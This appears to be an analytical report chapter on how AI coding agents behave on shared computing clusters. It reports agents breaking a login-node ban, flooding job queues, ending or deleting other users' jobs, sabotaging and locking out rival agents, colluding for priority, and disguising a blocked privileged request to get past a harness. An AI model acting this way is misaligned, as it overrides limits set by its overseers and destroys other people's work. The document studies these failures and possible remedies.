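Harvard's logs show which commands agents ran but not their instructions. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a case study from University College Dublin, describes both. The researchers left one agent to design image-recognition networks on a shared Slurm cluster for about ten weeks. It submitted about 150 training jobs, which used some 2,400 GPU-hours. Early in the run, it tried to train on the login node. Its instructions prohibited this, and the ban may already have been in place at the time.

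The agent was a light user of the cluster. It used the equivalent of about 1.4 GPUs running around the clock, and it submitted far fewer jobs than the average agent user at Harvard. The difference probably comes mostly from how Safdar and Saadeldin set up the work.

### How the loop worked

Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. The agent read its research log, a text file that served as its memory between sessions.
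2. It proposed a single change to the network and, in later phases, could search the literature for ideas.
3. It edited the code or configuration and checked that the network stayed within its size and compute budget.
4. It wrote the plan into the log, submitted one job to Slurm and ended its turn.
5. When the job finished, an outside program woke the agent, which read the training output and logged the result.
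6. If the result beat the best so far, the agent kept the change. Otherwise it restored the old code.

Queueing and training took up about 90% of the ten weeks, so what the agent did while it waited mattered a good deal.

Three documents governed the agent's behavior. A research brief set out the scientific question and the budget. A workflow template described the loop and prohibited polling the scheduler, training on the login node, and running more than one experiment at a time. A short rule, which Safdar and Saadeldin added after the first 42 experiments, required the agent to cite earlier work for each proposal or label it a guess.

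Two of the three prohibitions were meant to help the research itself. Safdar and Saadeldin banned parallel experiments to see the effect of each change separately, and they banned polling because it used up tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) and led to misread job statuses. They don't mention load on the scheduler. An agent that obeyed these two rules was considerate to other users only as a side effect. The run therefore gives little evidence on whether an agent will hold back when that benefits only other people, for example by leaving GPUs free in a busy week.

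### Attempts to train on the login node

The ban on login-node training protects other users, and the agent tried to break it early in the first phase. Safdar and Saadeldin responded with a wrapper that blocks training commands outside a Slurm job. A check like this can be simple, because Slurm sets the variable `SLURM_JOB_ID` inside every job and a script can look for it.

One part of the appendix reports "one observed violation" and another reports two attempts. Both could be right if, say, one attempt crashed before any training began. The paper doesn't say how long either process ran or whether anyone else on the node was affected.

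Whether the ban was already in the agent's instructions matters more, and the paper is unclear on this too. In the appendix on infrastructure, Safdar and Saadeldin write that they enforced the ban through an instruction in the brief and, after the violation, through the wrapper as well. The natural reading is that the ban came before the violation. Their table of human interventions supports this reading, since it lists the workflow template among the documents issued at the start and mentions no later login-node rule. But the table is weak evidence because it leaves out the wrapper, even though they call it complete.

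Other passages suggest that the ban may have come later. Safdar and Saadeldin updated the template only to add constraints after seeing failures, and they write that each failure was fixable "but only after it appeared". The login-node rule could have been one of those additions. Dated versions of the template would show whether it was. According to one passage, the revisions are in the supplementary materials, but another passage lists only the final versions.

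The ban probably came first, in which case the agent broke a rule it had in writing. If the ban came later, ignorance is still a poor explanation, because cluster manuals so often include the rule.

The agent may also have failed to connect the rule with what it was doing. It was evidently working in a terminal session outside any job, since otherwise the wrapper would have had nothing to refuse. As at Harvard, a training command typed in such a session runs on that same machine by default. The agent might also have meant only to check that the code started, and not thought of that as training. The paper doesn't quote the agent's reasoning at those moments, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

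The failure isn't unique to Dublin. The Center for AI Safety's *How to Set Up Claude Code on the Cluster (CCCCC)* has a troubleshooting entry headed "Claude tries to run training on the login node". Users there load a shared file of cluster rules into every session. The entry advises them to check that the file has loaded and to tell Claude to use Slurm. This advice treats the problem as missing information, which may be right for that cluster but is probably wrong for Dublin. The guide doesn't say how often the problem occurs.

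Other long runs from 2026 mostly avoided the situation:

- Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends starting the agent inside a Slurm job on a compute node. Its example reserves a GPU for 48 hours, though the GPU may sit idle while the agent reads and writes code, which goes against the norm of requesting only what a job needs.
- The installer described in *ASCEND* (2026) recommends running the agent on the researcher's own computer when a site has shared login nodes.
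- Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave each of four agents its own node with eight GPUs for 104 hours and had them start jobs through a single command.

The lack of reported login-node violations in these projects is therefore not much evidence that their agents would have respected a ban.

### Waiting without polling

During the first phase, Safdar and Saadeldin amended the brief to tell the agent to end its turn after submitting a job "rather than poll the scheduler itself". This implies that the agent had been polling, though they don't say how often. Elsewhere they give a nearly opposite reason for the instruction, which is that the agent sometimes treated its work as finished after submitting a job and didn't wait for the result.

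Both problems can have the same cause. If nothing prompts an agent when its job ends, it has to either keep checking or risk never resuming work. Safdar and Saadeldin wrote a short shell script that monitored the job's log file for a line marking the end of the run, then entered a new prompt in the agent's terminal.

This script sends no queries to the scheduler and puts very little load on the file system. Checking the file every ten seconds for the full ten weeks would take about 600,000 checks, which a busy supercomputer's metadata service could handle in a few seconds. A more practical weakness is that a job killed for running out of time or memory may never write its final line, so the agent could keep waiting.

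Having a script do the waiting also saves tokens. *The Agent Board* (2026) reports a simulation in which a small language model waited for jobs of different lengths. When it polled in the simplest way, a ten-minute job used 273 tokens on average and a 24-hour job used 152,025. That is more than 550 times as many tokens for a job 144 times as long, presumably because the model reread all its earlier checks with each new one. A simple outside watcher used fewer tokens than the paper's own, more elaborate notification system at every job length.

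*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when agents monitored simulated websites for up to 40 minutes. Agents built on GPT-5.4 cost $4.65 and completed 56% of the tasks when they had to sleep and check the page again. With a tool that woke them when the page changed, they cost $0.48 and completed 69%.

On polling, the user's interests mostly match everyone else's, so this norm should be one of the easier ones to get agents to follow. The main obstacle is that the harness needs a way to wake the agent.

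In some systems, though, other software still polls on the agent's behalf. *Diamond Agent* describes tests in which Claude Code and Codex waited 37 and 84 minutes for jobs without making any status calls, while the service behind them kept checking. In a separate 27-hour test, the service refreshed its view of four clusters about every three minutes. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), a supervisor program polls the scheduler at a fixed rate while the agent makes the research decisions. A person can then set the interval once, so the agent doesn't have to guess it.

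Ending the turn works only if the wake-up comes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that started training in the background and ended its turn, relying on a scheduled wake-up it had never tested. The session ended before the wake-up came, the system deleted the agent's container with the training process inside, and the agent submitted no predictions. An agent that has seen this might reasonably prefer to poll.

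### Queued jobs that the agent took for running ones

The Dublin agent also sometimes misread Slurm's output and concluded that a queued job was running, which led it to misinterpret results. Safdar and Saadeldin added a second wrapper that reduced the status command's output to "queued", "running" or "finished". The misreading broke no norm, but it affects the case against polling, because an agent that checks often may still not know what its job is doing.

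In a more extreme example from *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent sent more than 55 monitoring messages in a little over ten minutes without realising that its training run had stalled. In another run, an agent noticed that the log file had stopped changing, decided the output was probably delayed, and kept waiting for a process that had crashed. Simplified status output wouldn't have helped there, because a scheduler can list a job as running while the program inside it does nothing.

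### Explicit instructions and mechanical enforcement

Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that all the failures on their list follow one pattern, in which a discipline "implicit in a human researcher's habits" had to become an explicit instruction or a mechanical check.

This fits some of their cases well. Few supervisors would think to tell a student that an experiment isn't finished until she has read the results. It fits the login-node case less well, because computing centres write that rule down and people break it anyway. Two other items on the list have little to do with habits: a crash that the agent diagnosed and fixed by itself, and the model provider's limit on token use.

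The conclusion also combines two remedies that work in different ways. If the ban was already in the brief, an explicit instruction had failed and the wrapper fixed the problem. If it wasn't, the wrapper was added too soon to find out whether an instruction alone would have been enough. Safdar and Saadeldin write that the fix for such failures was "almost always an instruction edit", but their list doesn't support this for the cluster. They fixed login-node training and misread statuses with wrappers, and the instruction to stop polling depended on a script that could wake the agent.

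They acknowledge the limits of a single run with one agent on one problem. The run shows that an agent able to carry out about a hundred experiments can still try to train on a login node, and that a simple wrapper didn't prevent it from doing useful work afterwards. One run can't give a violation rate, and another model might never have made the attempt, or might have made it every week.

The paper reports no login-node violations after the first phase, but this doesn't show that the agent had learned the norm. Once the wrapper was in place, an agent that had learned to use Slurm and one that kept trying to train on the login node and being refused would both have produced a clean record. The number of refusals would help distinguish them, but the paper doesn't report it. A person also spent one to two hours a day watching for failures while the run was active. Since nobody retrained the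 model, any lesson that outlasted a session had to be in the log or the instructions.

Agents can also stop following written instructions during a long run. Slanináková (2026), in *Training a language model from scratch with e-INFRA AI agents*, ran an agent on a Czech research service and found that after hundreds of experiments it began to ignore its instructions for saving results. She attributes this to the amount of text the model had to keep in context. Her edits to the instruction file also sometimes disappeared, because the agent ran `git reset --hard` after failed experiments, which discarded any edits she hadn't committed. Neither problem would have affected a wrapper outside the project folder.

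Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, ran the kind of comparison the Dublin study lacks, but tested scientific habits rather than cluster etiquette. Sixteen agents with the same model and harness each had a week to search a database for materials that store methane. Kim gave them all the same scientific norms but enforced checks on only eight, chosen at random. All eight checked agents reran their final calculation from saved files before reporting it, while only one of the unchecked agents did. The checked agents also had an appendix that spelled out this requirement, so clearer wording may explain part of the gap.

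A similar experiment could test login-node training without putting other users at risk. Every agent would work behind a wrapper that blocks and counts attempts to train on the login node, and only half of the briefs would include the ban. Comparing the number of blocked attempts in the two groups would show how much the written rule affects how often agents try.

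## Agents competing for places in one job queue

The Dublin agent worked alone, and a short script was enough to stop it from polling. It's harder to get many agents to hold back when they're competing for places in the same queue, because an agent that holds back may lose its place to one that doesn't.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with finite bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

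The post describes the experiment in three sentences, without giving the number of agents, the number of runs, the models or the prompt. One program polling at that rate would need 22 hours to make 2.4 million requests, while 45 programs would need half an hour. Anthropic also doesn't give the system's capacity. If the system could only have taken 117 jobs in that time anyway, the flood wasted requests but didn't block any jobs. The run may also have been the worst of many. Without the prompt, we can't tell whether the agents were told anything about polling. The experiment shows that agents can flood a queue, but not how often they do. The Harvard study reports nothing this extreme.

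### Why polling faster pays

Suppose a queue accepts one job a minute, chosen at random from the requests it receives in that minute. Ten agents share the queue and each sends one request a minute, so each has a one in ten chance of having its job accepted in any given minute.

If one of ten agents goes from one request a minute to 30 a second, it makes 1,800 of the 1,809 requests in a minute and gets 99.5% of the places. If the other nine copy it, each agent again gets one place in ten, but the queue now receives 18,000 requests a minute instead of ten. If handling those requests uses up bandwidth that the jobs need, all ten agents are worse off than before.

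An agent can't fix this by being considerate on its own. If it goes back to one request a minute while the others keep flooding the queue, it will wait an average of about eleven days for a place. The agents in Anthropic's experiment may have known that sending 30 requests a second is bad manners, but the norm against it, like many norms, is only worth following if enough others follow it too.

Checking on a Slurm job more often doesn't help it start, because a submitted job stays in the queue and, at centres that give weight to waiting time, gains priority as it waits. But where a centre limits how many jobs a user may have waiting, an agent with more jobs has a reason to keep trying to submit them once the user reaches the limit.

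### Copies of one model tend to choose alike

Incentives explain only part of this kind of behavior. In an early version of another experiment in the post, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) called `mvp-game-loop`. No agent gained anything by picking the same name. Anthropic explains that agents with the same model, harness and context tend to act alike even when they have a very large number of options.

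In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of 16 agents one job per agent and a choice of two simulated servers, one that could process six jobs a round and one that could process two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 12 groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna followed the same pattern. All 16 agents chose the larger server, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. Jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

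In a later test, nine agents had one round left, in which the larger server could complete six jobs and the smaller server two. If the other eight agents all chose the larger server, an agent that joined them had a six in nine chance of success, while one that chose the smaller server was certain to succeed. Four of the five models still sent nearly every request to the larger server, so about six jobs were completed and the smaller server was almost unused. Telling two of the models how many agents remained didn't solve the problem. Selfishness can't explain this result, because spreading out would have served each agent's own interest.

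On a real cluster, agents work on different projects for different people, and Anthropic expects them to vary more than they did in its experiments. But *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* reports that Claude Code had more users than any other agent on Harvard's cluster. Some events also affect everyone at once. For example, a hundred agents might all retry within the same second when a cluster comes back from maintenance.

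Mixing different models may not help either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that diversity made overload worse when a resource was scarce. But its seven agents ran on small, old models such as GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current coding agents.

### One query for 200 jobs

Suppose an agent has 200 jobs in the queue and runs a script for each one that queries the scheduler every second to see whether the job has started. Together the scripts make 12,000 requests a minute, or 17.3 million a day.

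The `squeue` command can list all of a user's jobs in one reply. If the agent runs it once a minute instead, it makes 1,440 requests a day. It learns of each change about 30 seconds late on average, which hardly matters for jobs that run for hours. The longer reply takes more work to produce, so the load falls by less than the full factor of 12,000, but still by a lot.

Combining the queries helps about as much as slowing them down. If each of the 200 scripts waited the five minutes that administrators usually recommend, they would still make 40 requests a minute in total. A single combined query sent once a minute would replace those 40 requests with one, and its information would never be more than a minute old.

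The University of Tübingen's *Good Conduct on the ML Cloud* gives the same polling advice as TACC, but all 200 scripts could follow it exactly and still cause this problem.

### How engineers made yielding automatic

Network engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s and dealt with much of it by having software hold back automatically. One method is exponential backoff, in which a program waits after a failed attempt and doubles the wait after each further failure. If the first wait is one second and every attempt fails, the program makes 12 attempts in the first hour, compared with 108,000 at 30 a second.

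Programs that fail at the same time will also retry at the same time, so engineers often add a random delay, called jitter, to each wait. Ezaki and colleagues found that similar randomness helped some models. When they gave each of the nine agents a different random number, without saying what it was for, groups running GPT-6.1 Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs instead of 6. When all nine got the same number, the average fell to 5.1. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending every request to the larger server until agents with low numbers were instructed to use the smaller one. It seems safer to have a program pick the random wait than to rely on the model to vary its behavior.

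#### Congestion control

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes how the software of the time made such collapses worse. When the network slowed down, computers sent second copies of packets (small units of data) that were only delayed, which slowed it further. The agents in Anthropic's experiment seem to have made the same mistake by asking again after each failure.

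Jacobson's remedy changed TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. Each sender keeps a limit on how many packets it can have in transit. It halves the limit when a packet is lost and otherwise raises it by at most one per round trip. A sender with a limit of 16 drops to 8 after a loss and needs eight round trips without a loss to get back to 16. The increase is slow because a network is easy to overload and takes a long time to recover. Jacobson tested four simultaneous transfers over one link, with and without the new rule. The rule reduced repeated packets from 4,000 out of 11,000 to 89 out of 8,281.

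Congestion control needs a signal that the network is congested and senders that slow down when they get it. Jacobson used lost packets as the signal. Later designs also used rising delay, which can show up before any packets are lost, according to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*. An agent's polling script could similarly time the scheduler's replies and check less often when they slow down. The agents in the job-queue experiment had a clear signal, since almost every request failed, but they didn't slow down.

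Jacobson and his collaborator Mike Karels got senders to comply by building the new rules into the networking software of Berkeley Unix. Computers running it slowed their sending automatically. A harness could do the same for agents by giving them a status command with backoff built in. However, Jacobson warned that senders can't ensure fair shares by themselves. Only the gateways, where traffic from different senders meets, have enough information to do that.

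#### Fairshare

On a cluster, the scheduler is in the gateway's position, and it applies fairshare whether or not users cooperate. Slurm's current default method, which SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* sets out, gives each account a score:

LF = S / U

S is the account's portion of the assigned shares and U is its portion of recent use. A score above 1 means the account has used less than its share.

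Suppose two labs have ten users each and equal shares. Lab A's agents have used 900,000 of the last million core-hours, and lab B has used the other 100,000. Lab A's score is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and lab B's is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Slurm then ranks all 20 users, with everyone in lab B above everyone in lab A, and converts the ranks to values between 0 and 1. If there are no ties, lab B's users get values from 1.0 down to 0.55, and lab A's get 0.5 down to 0.05.

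The ranking ignores how far lab A is over its share, so its users would have got the same values if it had used 600,000 core-hours. SchedMD's *Depth-Oblivious Fair-share Factor* describes Slurm's original formula, F = 2^(−U/S), which does take the amount into account. It gives lab A 0.29, or 0.44 if the lab had used 600,000 core-hours. Arizona State University's *Slurm Fairshare Score* describes the university's own variant, which halves a user's score for every 10,000 core-hours, so 20,000 core-hours reduce it to 0.25.

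Lab A can recover by waiting. After an idle week at the default half-life of seven days, its 900,000 core-hours count as 450,000 and lab B's earlier use counts as 50,000. If lab B then runs jobs worth 400,000 core-hours, their counted use is equal.

Fairshare doesn't depend on goodwill, but it needs accurate accounts and a scheduler that every job has to go through. It wouldn't have stopped the flood in Anthropic's experiment because, by default, SchedMD's scheduler counts only the processor time allocated to jobs. An agent could send it millions of status requests without losing priority. Preventing that takes a separate limit on requests.

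### Whether agents could agree on a protocol

Anthropic suggests a different remedy, a central forum where agents can agree on best practices and protocols. It says the forum's success depends on the agents' prompting and motivations, and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate. That is a big condition, because agents already inclined to share may need the forum least. Anthropic doesn't report trying a forum in the job-queue experiment.

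The post's other experiments give mixed evidence on whether agents would agree to poll more slowly. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, so they can quickly reach a deal that benefits all of them, as slower polling would. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, agents all defected at the same time even though they could communicate. Agents with conflicting instructions may not reach a deal at all, and in another experiment they sabotaged each other's work.

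*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested communication more directly, using a classic puzzle about shared resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up one fork and holds on to it, nobody can eat. Agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of episodes without messages and in 87% when they exchanged one round of messages before acting. With three rounds, they didn't get stuck in any of 20 episodes.

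A forum can therefore work if agents have time to adjust their plans to each other's. But instructing some agents in the prompt to take the right fork first and others the left worked just as well, without any messages. The game is also easier than a job queue in one respect, because getting stuck hurts every agent, whereas an agent that secretly polls a queue faster than agreed gets more of its jobs accepted.

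Agreements like that probably need enforcement. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for a limited supply of cheap GPU hours, with the option of paying a fee to secure a place. Sometimes two agents fast-tracked each other's jobs and delayed everyone else's. Across their experiments, warnings and instructions to behave fairly often failed to stop unfair behavior when agents benefited from it and nothing in the environment prevented it. A forum could make this worse for people who aren't on it if the agents use it to agree on who goes first.

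A computing centre can control polling without any agreement among the agents, by limiting requests and supplying a status command that combines them. A forum would be more useful for decisions that fairshare can't make, such as letting a labmate's job go first because her paper is due on Friday. The agents would have to know about the deadline and have their users' permission to delay their own work.

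## Agents that stopped other users' work

An agent can slow other people's work by flooding a job queue, or end it by killing a process, cancelling a job or deleting a machine. The norm is to leave other people's processes alone and, if one seems to be stuck or in the way, to ask its owner.

Manuals hardly need to explain the norm against stopping other users' work, because the system enforces most of it. Slurm lets ordinary users cancel only their own jobs, and Linux mostly limited the agents at Harvard to killing their own users' processes.

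But this protection depends on accounts. If a student runs three agents under her account, the cluster treats them as one user, and each agent can cancel the jobs of the other two. An agent can also stop anyone's work if it has administrator rights or controls a service that runs jobs for a whole team. In these situations the norm is the only protection, and much of it is unwritten. A job that has used no GPU for an hour may have crashed or still be loading data, and manuals rarely specify how long to wait for a colleague's reply before stopping the job.

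### One evaluation ended, and everyone else's with it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes several incidents from testing and internal use. In one, a researcher asked an early version of the model to end a specific evaluation (a test of an AI model) that was running on a server and had stopped producing useful results. The agent ended it in a way that took down all similar evaluations, including every other user's, even though it had received "specific warnings to be careful about this".

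This is good evidence that the incident happened, since Anthropic had access to the records and no obvious reason to make its own model look worse. But the account is only two sentences long. It describes the evaluations as costly but omits how many the agent stopped, what command it used, and who issued the warnings. The researcher may have typed a warning into the request, or the agent may have read one hours earlier in a long document. Either way, the agent had been told about the danger, so it probably knew the norm.

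The agent may not have understood what its command would do. If one shared program launches everybody's evaluations, for example, stopping that program ends all of them. An agent that didn't check what else depended on the program could have taken the warning seriously and still caused the damage. Anthropic calls the action reckless, but says in a footnote that it uses the word loosely, for cases where the model appears to ignore common sense or an explicit safety constraint. It doesn't mean the word to imply anything about the model's reasoning.

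Anthropic is fairly confident that in this incident and others like it, the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. That seems right here, because ending everyone's evaluations served no apparent purpose beyond ending the intended one.

### The sub-agent that deleted a cluster's jobs

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a review of the dangers its models pose, includes a similar case. As the security blog ai.rud.is recounts in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents (agents that work for another agent) with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic wasn't monitoring any of this, and the sub-agents went unnoticed until one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

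Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no log to confirm this. The most important open question is whether the sub-agent knew the jobs belonged to other people, because that determines whether it needed better information or something to stop it.

People had made mistakes before the sub-agent did. With permission checks on, the harness might have prompted someone to approve the deletion. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that any particular mistake this basic is unlikely, but some mistake of this kind is bound to happen. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters.

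When several agents share an account, one can easily cancel another's jobs by accident. Suppose three agents have 100 Slurm jobs under one account. Agent A submitted 40 and agent B submitted 35, all called `train`, and agent C submitted 25 with other names. A now wants to cancel its own jobs. Slurm gives every job a number at submission, so A can cancel exactly the right jobs if it kept the numbers. If the numbers have dropped out of the text the model can hold, A may instead select jobs by name, which would also cancel B's 35, or by account, which would cancel all 100.

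| How agent A selects the jobs | Jobs cancelled | Jobs that belonged to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| By the job numbers it kept | 40 | 0 |
| By the name `train` | 75 | 35 |
| By account | 100 | 60 |

Slurm would accept all three commands, because every job belongs to the same account. Two agents could plausibly pick the same name, since copies of one model tend to make similar choices. An agent can mostly avoid the problem by putting a unique label in its job names and listing the matching jobs before it cancels them.

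### Rival agents and machines the user hadn't named

Anthropic's Risk Report also describes a case in which agents running Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, killed one another. They had ended up in the same working directory by mistake, with shared rate limits (caps on how many requests they could make in a given time). Each request one agent made left fewer for the others, so the agents had something to gain from stopping each other, which wasn't obviously true of the sub-agent that deleted the jobs. They may not have acted for that reason, though, since agents in one directory can also mistake each other's processes for leftovers of their own.

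OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a different kind of overreach, in which the agent cleaned up virtual machines that its user hadn't named. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them. Cleaning them up is risky because a machine that somebody needs next week can look abandoned if it is idle and has a name like `test-3`. Since the user hadn't named these machines, the agent must have inferred that it could remove them. The user could have answered a question about them in a minute, whereas a deleted machine may have held the only copy of somebody's results.

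In the least certain case, known only from a single social media post, an agent running in Codex reportedly cancelled the runs of two sibling agents for "stealing" GPUs. One post is not enough to establish what the agents' instructions were, or whether the user had divided the GPUs among them. But if "stealing" was the agent's own word, it had detected that others were using the GPUs and objected to it. The complaint might have been fair if the user had reserved those GPUs for the first agent, but it would still have been up to the user to decide whose runs should stop.

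### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic studied this kind of conflict in an experiment inspired by behavior it had seen in real-world use. In each episode, three copies of the same model used Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) written in Python. Each agent had to rewrite this backend in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

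The three tasks couldn't all succeed, because whenever one agent deployed its version, it replaced another's. An engineer whose work kept disappearing would probably suspect that a colleague was working on the same system, and ask. All the models Anthropic tested instead quickly assumed that the other agents were getting in their way on purpose. They began to sabotage each other, stopping rival programs, locking other agents out of the machine and disguising their own programs to prevent their removal.

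Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to go on.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, for example by standing down.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still unresolved when time ran out.

Most episodes with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

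In many of the episodes that went well, the agents realized that the other agents had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left apologies in the shared code, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote of the others: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly".

The 98% truce rate describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic writes that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively. On a real cluster, a truce would restore the other agents' access but not their lost work. A three-day training run with no saved checkpoints would have to start again. The truce rate doesn't show the share of episodes in which no agent stopped another's work, which is needed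 to judge whether agents leave other people's processes alone.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents reached an odd truce by agreeing to a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each language. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust. It won, and the losers let it have the codebase. If each agent had been working for a different person, two of the agents would have bargained away their users' tasks. This is better than sabotage, but stopping to ask a person leaves the decision with someone entitled to make it. Anthropic's categories count both the tournament and stopping to ask as truces.

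The experiment gave agents administrator rights on the shared machine, which most cluster users never get. Agents on a well-run cluster would have fewer ways to disrupt each other's work, so the results are most relevant to agents that share one account or manage a team's servers. Every episode also used three copies of one model, and a truce needs everyone's agreement. A Mythos 5 agent might offer a truce that an Opus 4.6 agent doesn't accept, but the experiment didn't test mixed groups.

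### Whether the agents knew, and whether it mattered

An agent may stop someone's work because it doesn't realize the work belongs to anyone. Anthropic interprets the deleted jobs this way, and the same may be true of the virtual machines. Better labels would probably help. If every job carried the name of the agent that submitted it, an agent trying to delete only its own jobs could tell which ones to leave alone.

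Labels would have helped much less in the migration experiment, where the sabotage started after the agents noticed one another. They knew that someone else was responsible for the competing programs and treated those programs as obstacles. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic similarly found that Mythos Preview sometimes takes concerning actions to work around whatever blocks its task. Such persistence is useful when the obstacle is a missing software library, but it causes trouble when the obstacle is a colleague's computing job.

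Some agents also took the norm into account and still considered breaking it. In the experiment, a Mythos Preview agent thought about revoking the others' access and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against the risk of an endless conflict that would leave the service unusable. An administrator faced with two runaway scripts might well suspend both accounts for the same reason, but unlike the agent, an administrator has the authority to do that and no stake in which script wins.

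Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also provides evidence against ignorance as a general explanation. It reports that Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The finding covers destructive actions in general, so it can't show whether a particular agent knew it was doing something wrong when it stopped another user's job.

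Explicit warnings didn't always help either. According to Anthropic, early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally tried to get round an obstacle after a warning from the harness not to. In one case, the harness blocked an agent from starting a process with raised permissions. The agent acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again, but the harness blocked that too. This agent clearly knew about the restriction, whereas the agent in the evaluation incident may have tried to heed the warning and failed.

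Anthropic suspects that whether agents settle a conflict depends partly on whether the model consistently considers the others' goals and likely reactions. It found that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. It also sees a tension between people wanting agents to solve problems unsupervised and wanting them to stop and defer to a human when a situation is ambiguous.

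Training may make that balance harder to achieve. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that as reward-based training becomes more aggressive, overeager agents may turn small mistakes into conflicts, even in settings meant to be cooperative. This is plausible because an agent rewarded for finishing its task has little incentive to learn when to give up. But the warning is about future training, and neither the incidents nor the migration experiment tested it.

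Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with a fairly simple experiment. They could give agents the same cleanup task many times on a simulated cluster, changing one thing at a time. In some runs, the other jobs would carry a colleague's name. In others, they would hold GPUs that the agent needed, or the request would include a warning. If the name alone prevented the deletions, the agents had mostly lacked information. If the agents deleted named jobs only when they needed the GPUs, rivalry would be the better explanation.

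### Low rates and newer models

One could reasonably reply that such incidents are rare and that models are improving. Anthropic saw "a few dozen significant incidents" while its staff used Mythos Preview internally, including leaks and other misbehavior as well as stopped jobs. Nearly all involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic changed the training in response and believes the final version is greatly improved, although the tendency hasn't disappeared completely. The truce rates of newer models in the migration experiment also support this reply.

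Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February 2026, and the system card came out six weeks later, on 7 April. A few dozen incidents in that time is several a week at one company, which makes the total less reassuring. Each session with an agent carried little risk, but incidents were this frequent because there were a great many sessions.

The same arithmetic applies to a university cluster. If 300 people each ran five agent sessions a day, and one session in 10,000 stopped somebody else's work, this would happen about once a week. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the true rate on any cluster could be much lower, particularly where permissions prevent users from interfering with each other's work. But a rate that seems negligible to the person running an agent can still mean regular disruption for everyone else, and one incident may affect many people, as it did when the evaluations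 went down.

Counts of known incidents also miss some cases. Anthropic automatically checks samples of its internal AI use, and staff then review around 50 of the most worrying records a week. Mowshowitz notes that the second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases also discards most of the genuine problems. People discovered the deleted jobs only because the damage was visible. If an agent cancelled a single job overnight, the owner could easily assume that the job had crashed, and the incident might never be counted.

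Mowshowitz says that the part of the Risk Report on misaligned models concentrates on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes, and argues for a broader definition of risk that includes incidental damage. Anthropic's narrower definition is defensible for estimating catastrophic risk, but it leaves out too much for a shared cluster, where users lose just as much whether or not the agent meant to delete their jobs.

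According to Anthropic, even early versions of Mythos Preview were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, but they could still do more harm because they were more capable and people gave them wider access and watched them less closely. Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the expert for harder climbs. Anthropic advised its partners not to use even the final version where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

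Newer models aren't better on every measure. Mythos 5 had a 98% truce rate, but in Anthropic's general tests of behavior it was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that making agents more intelligent or individually well behaved doesn't naturally lead them to coordinate.

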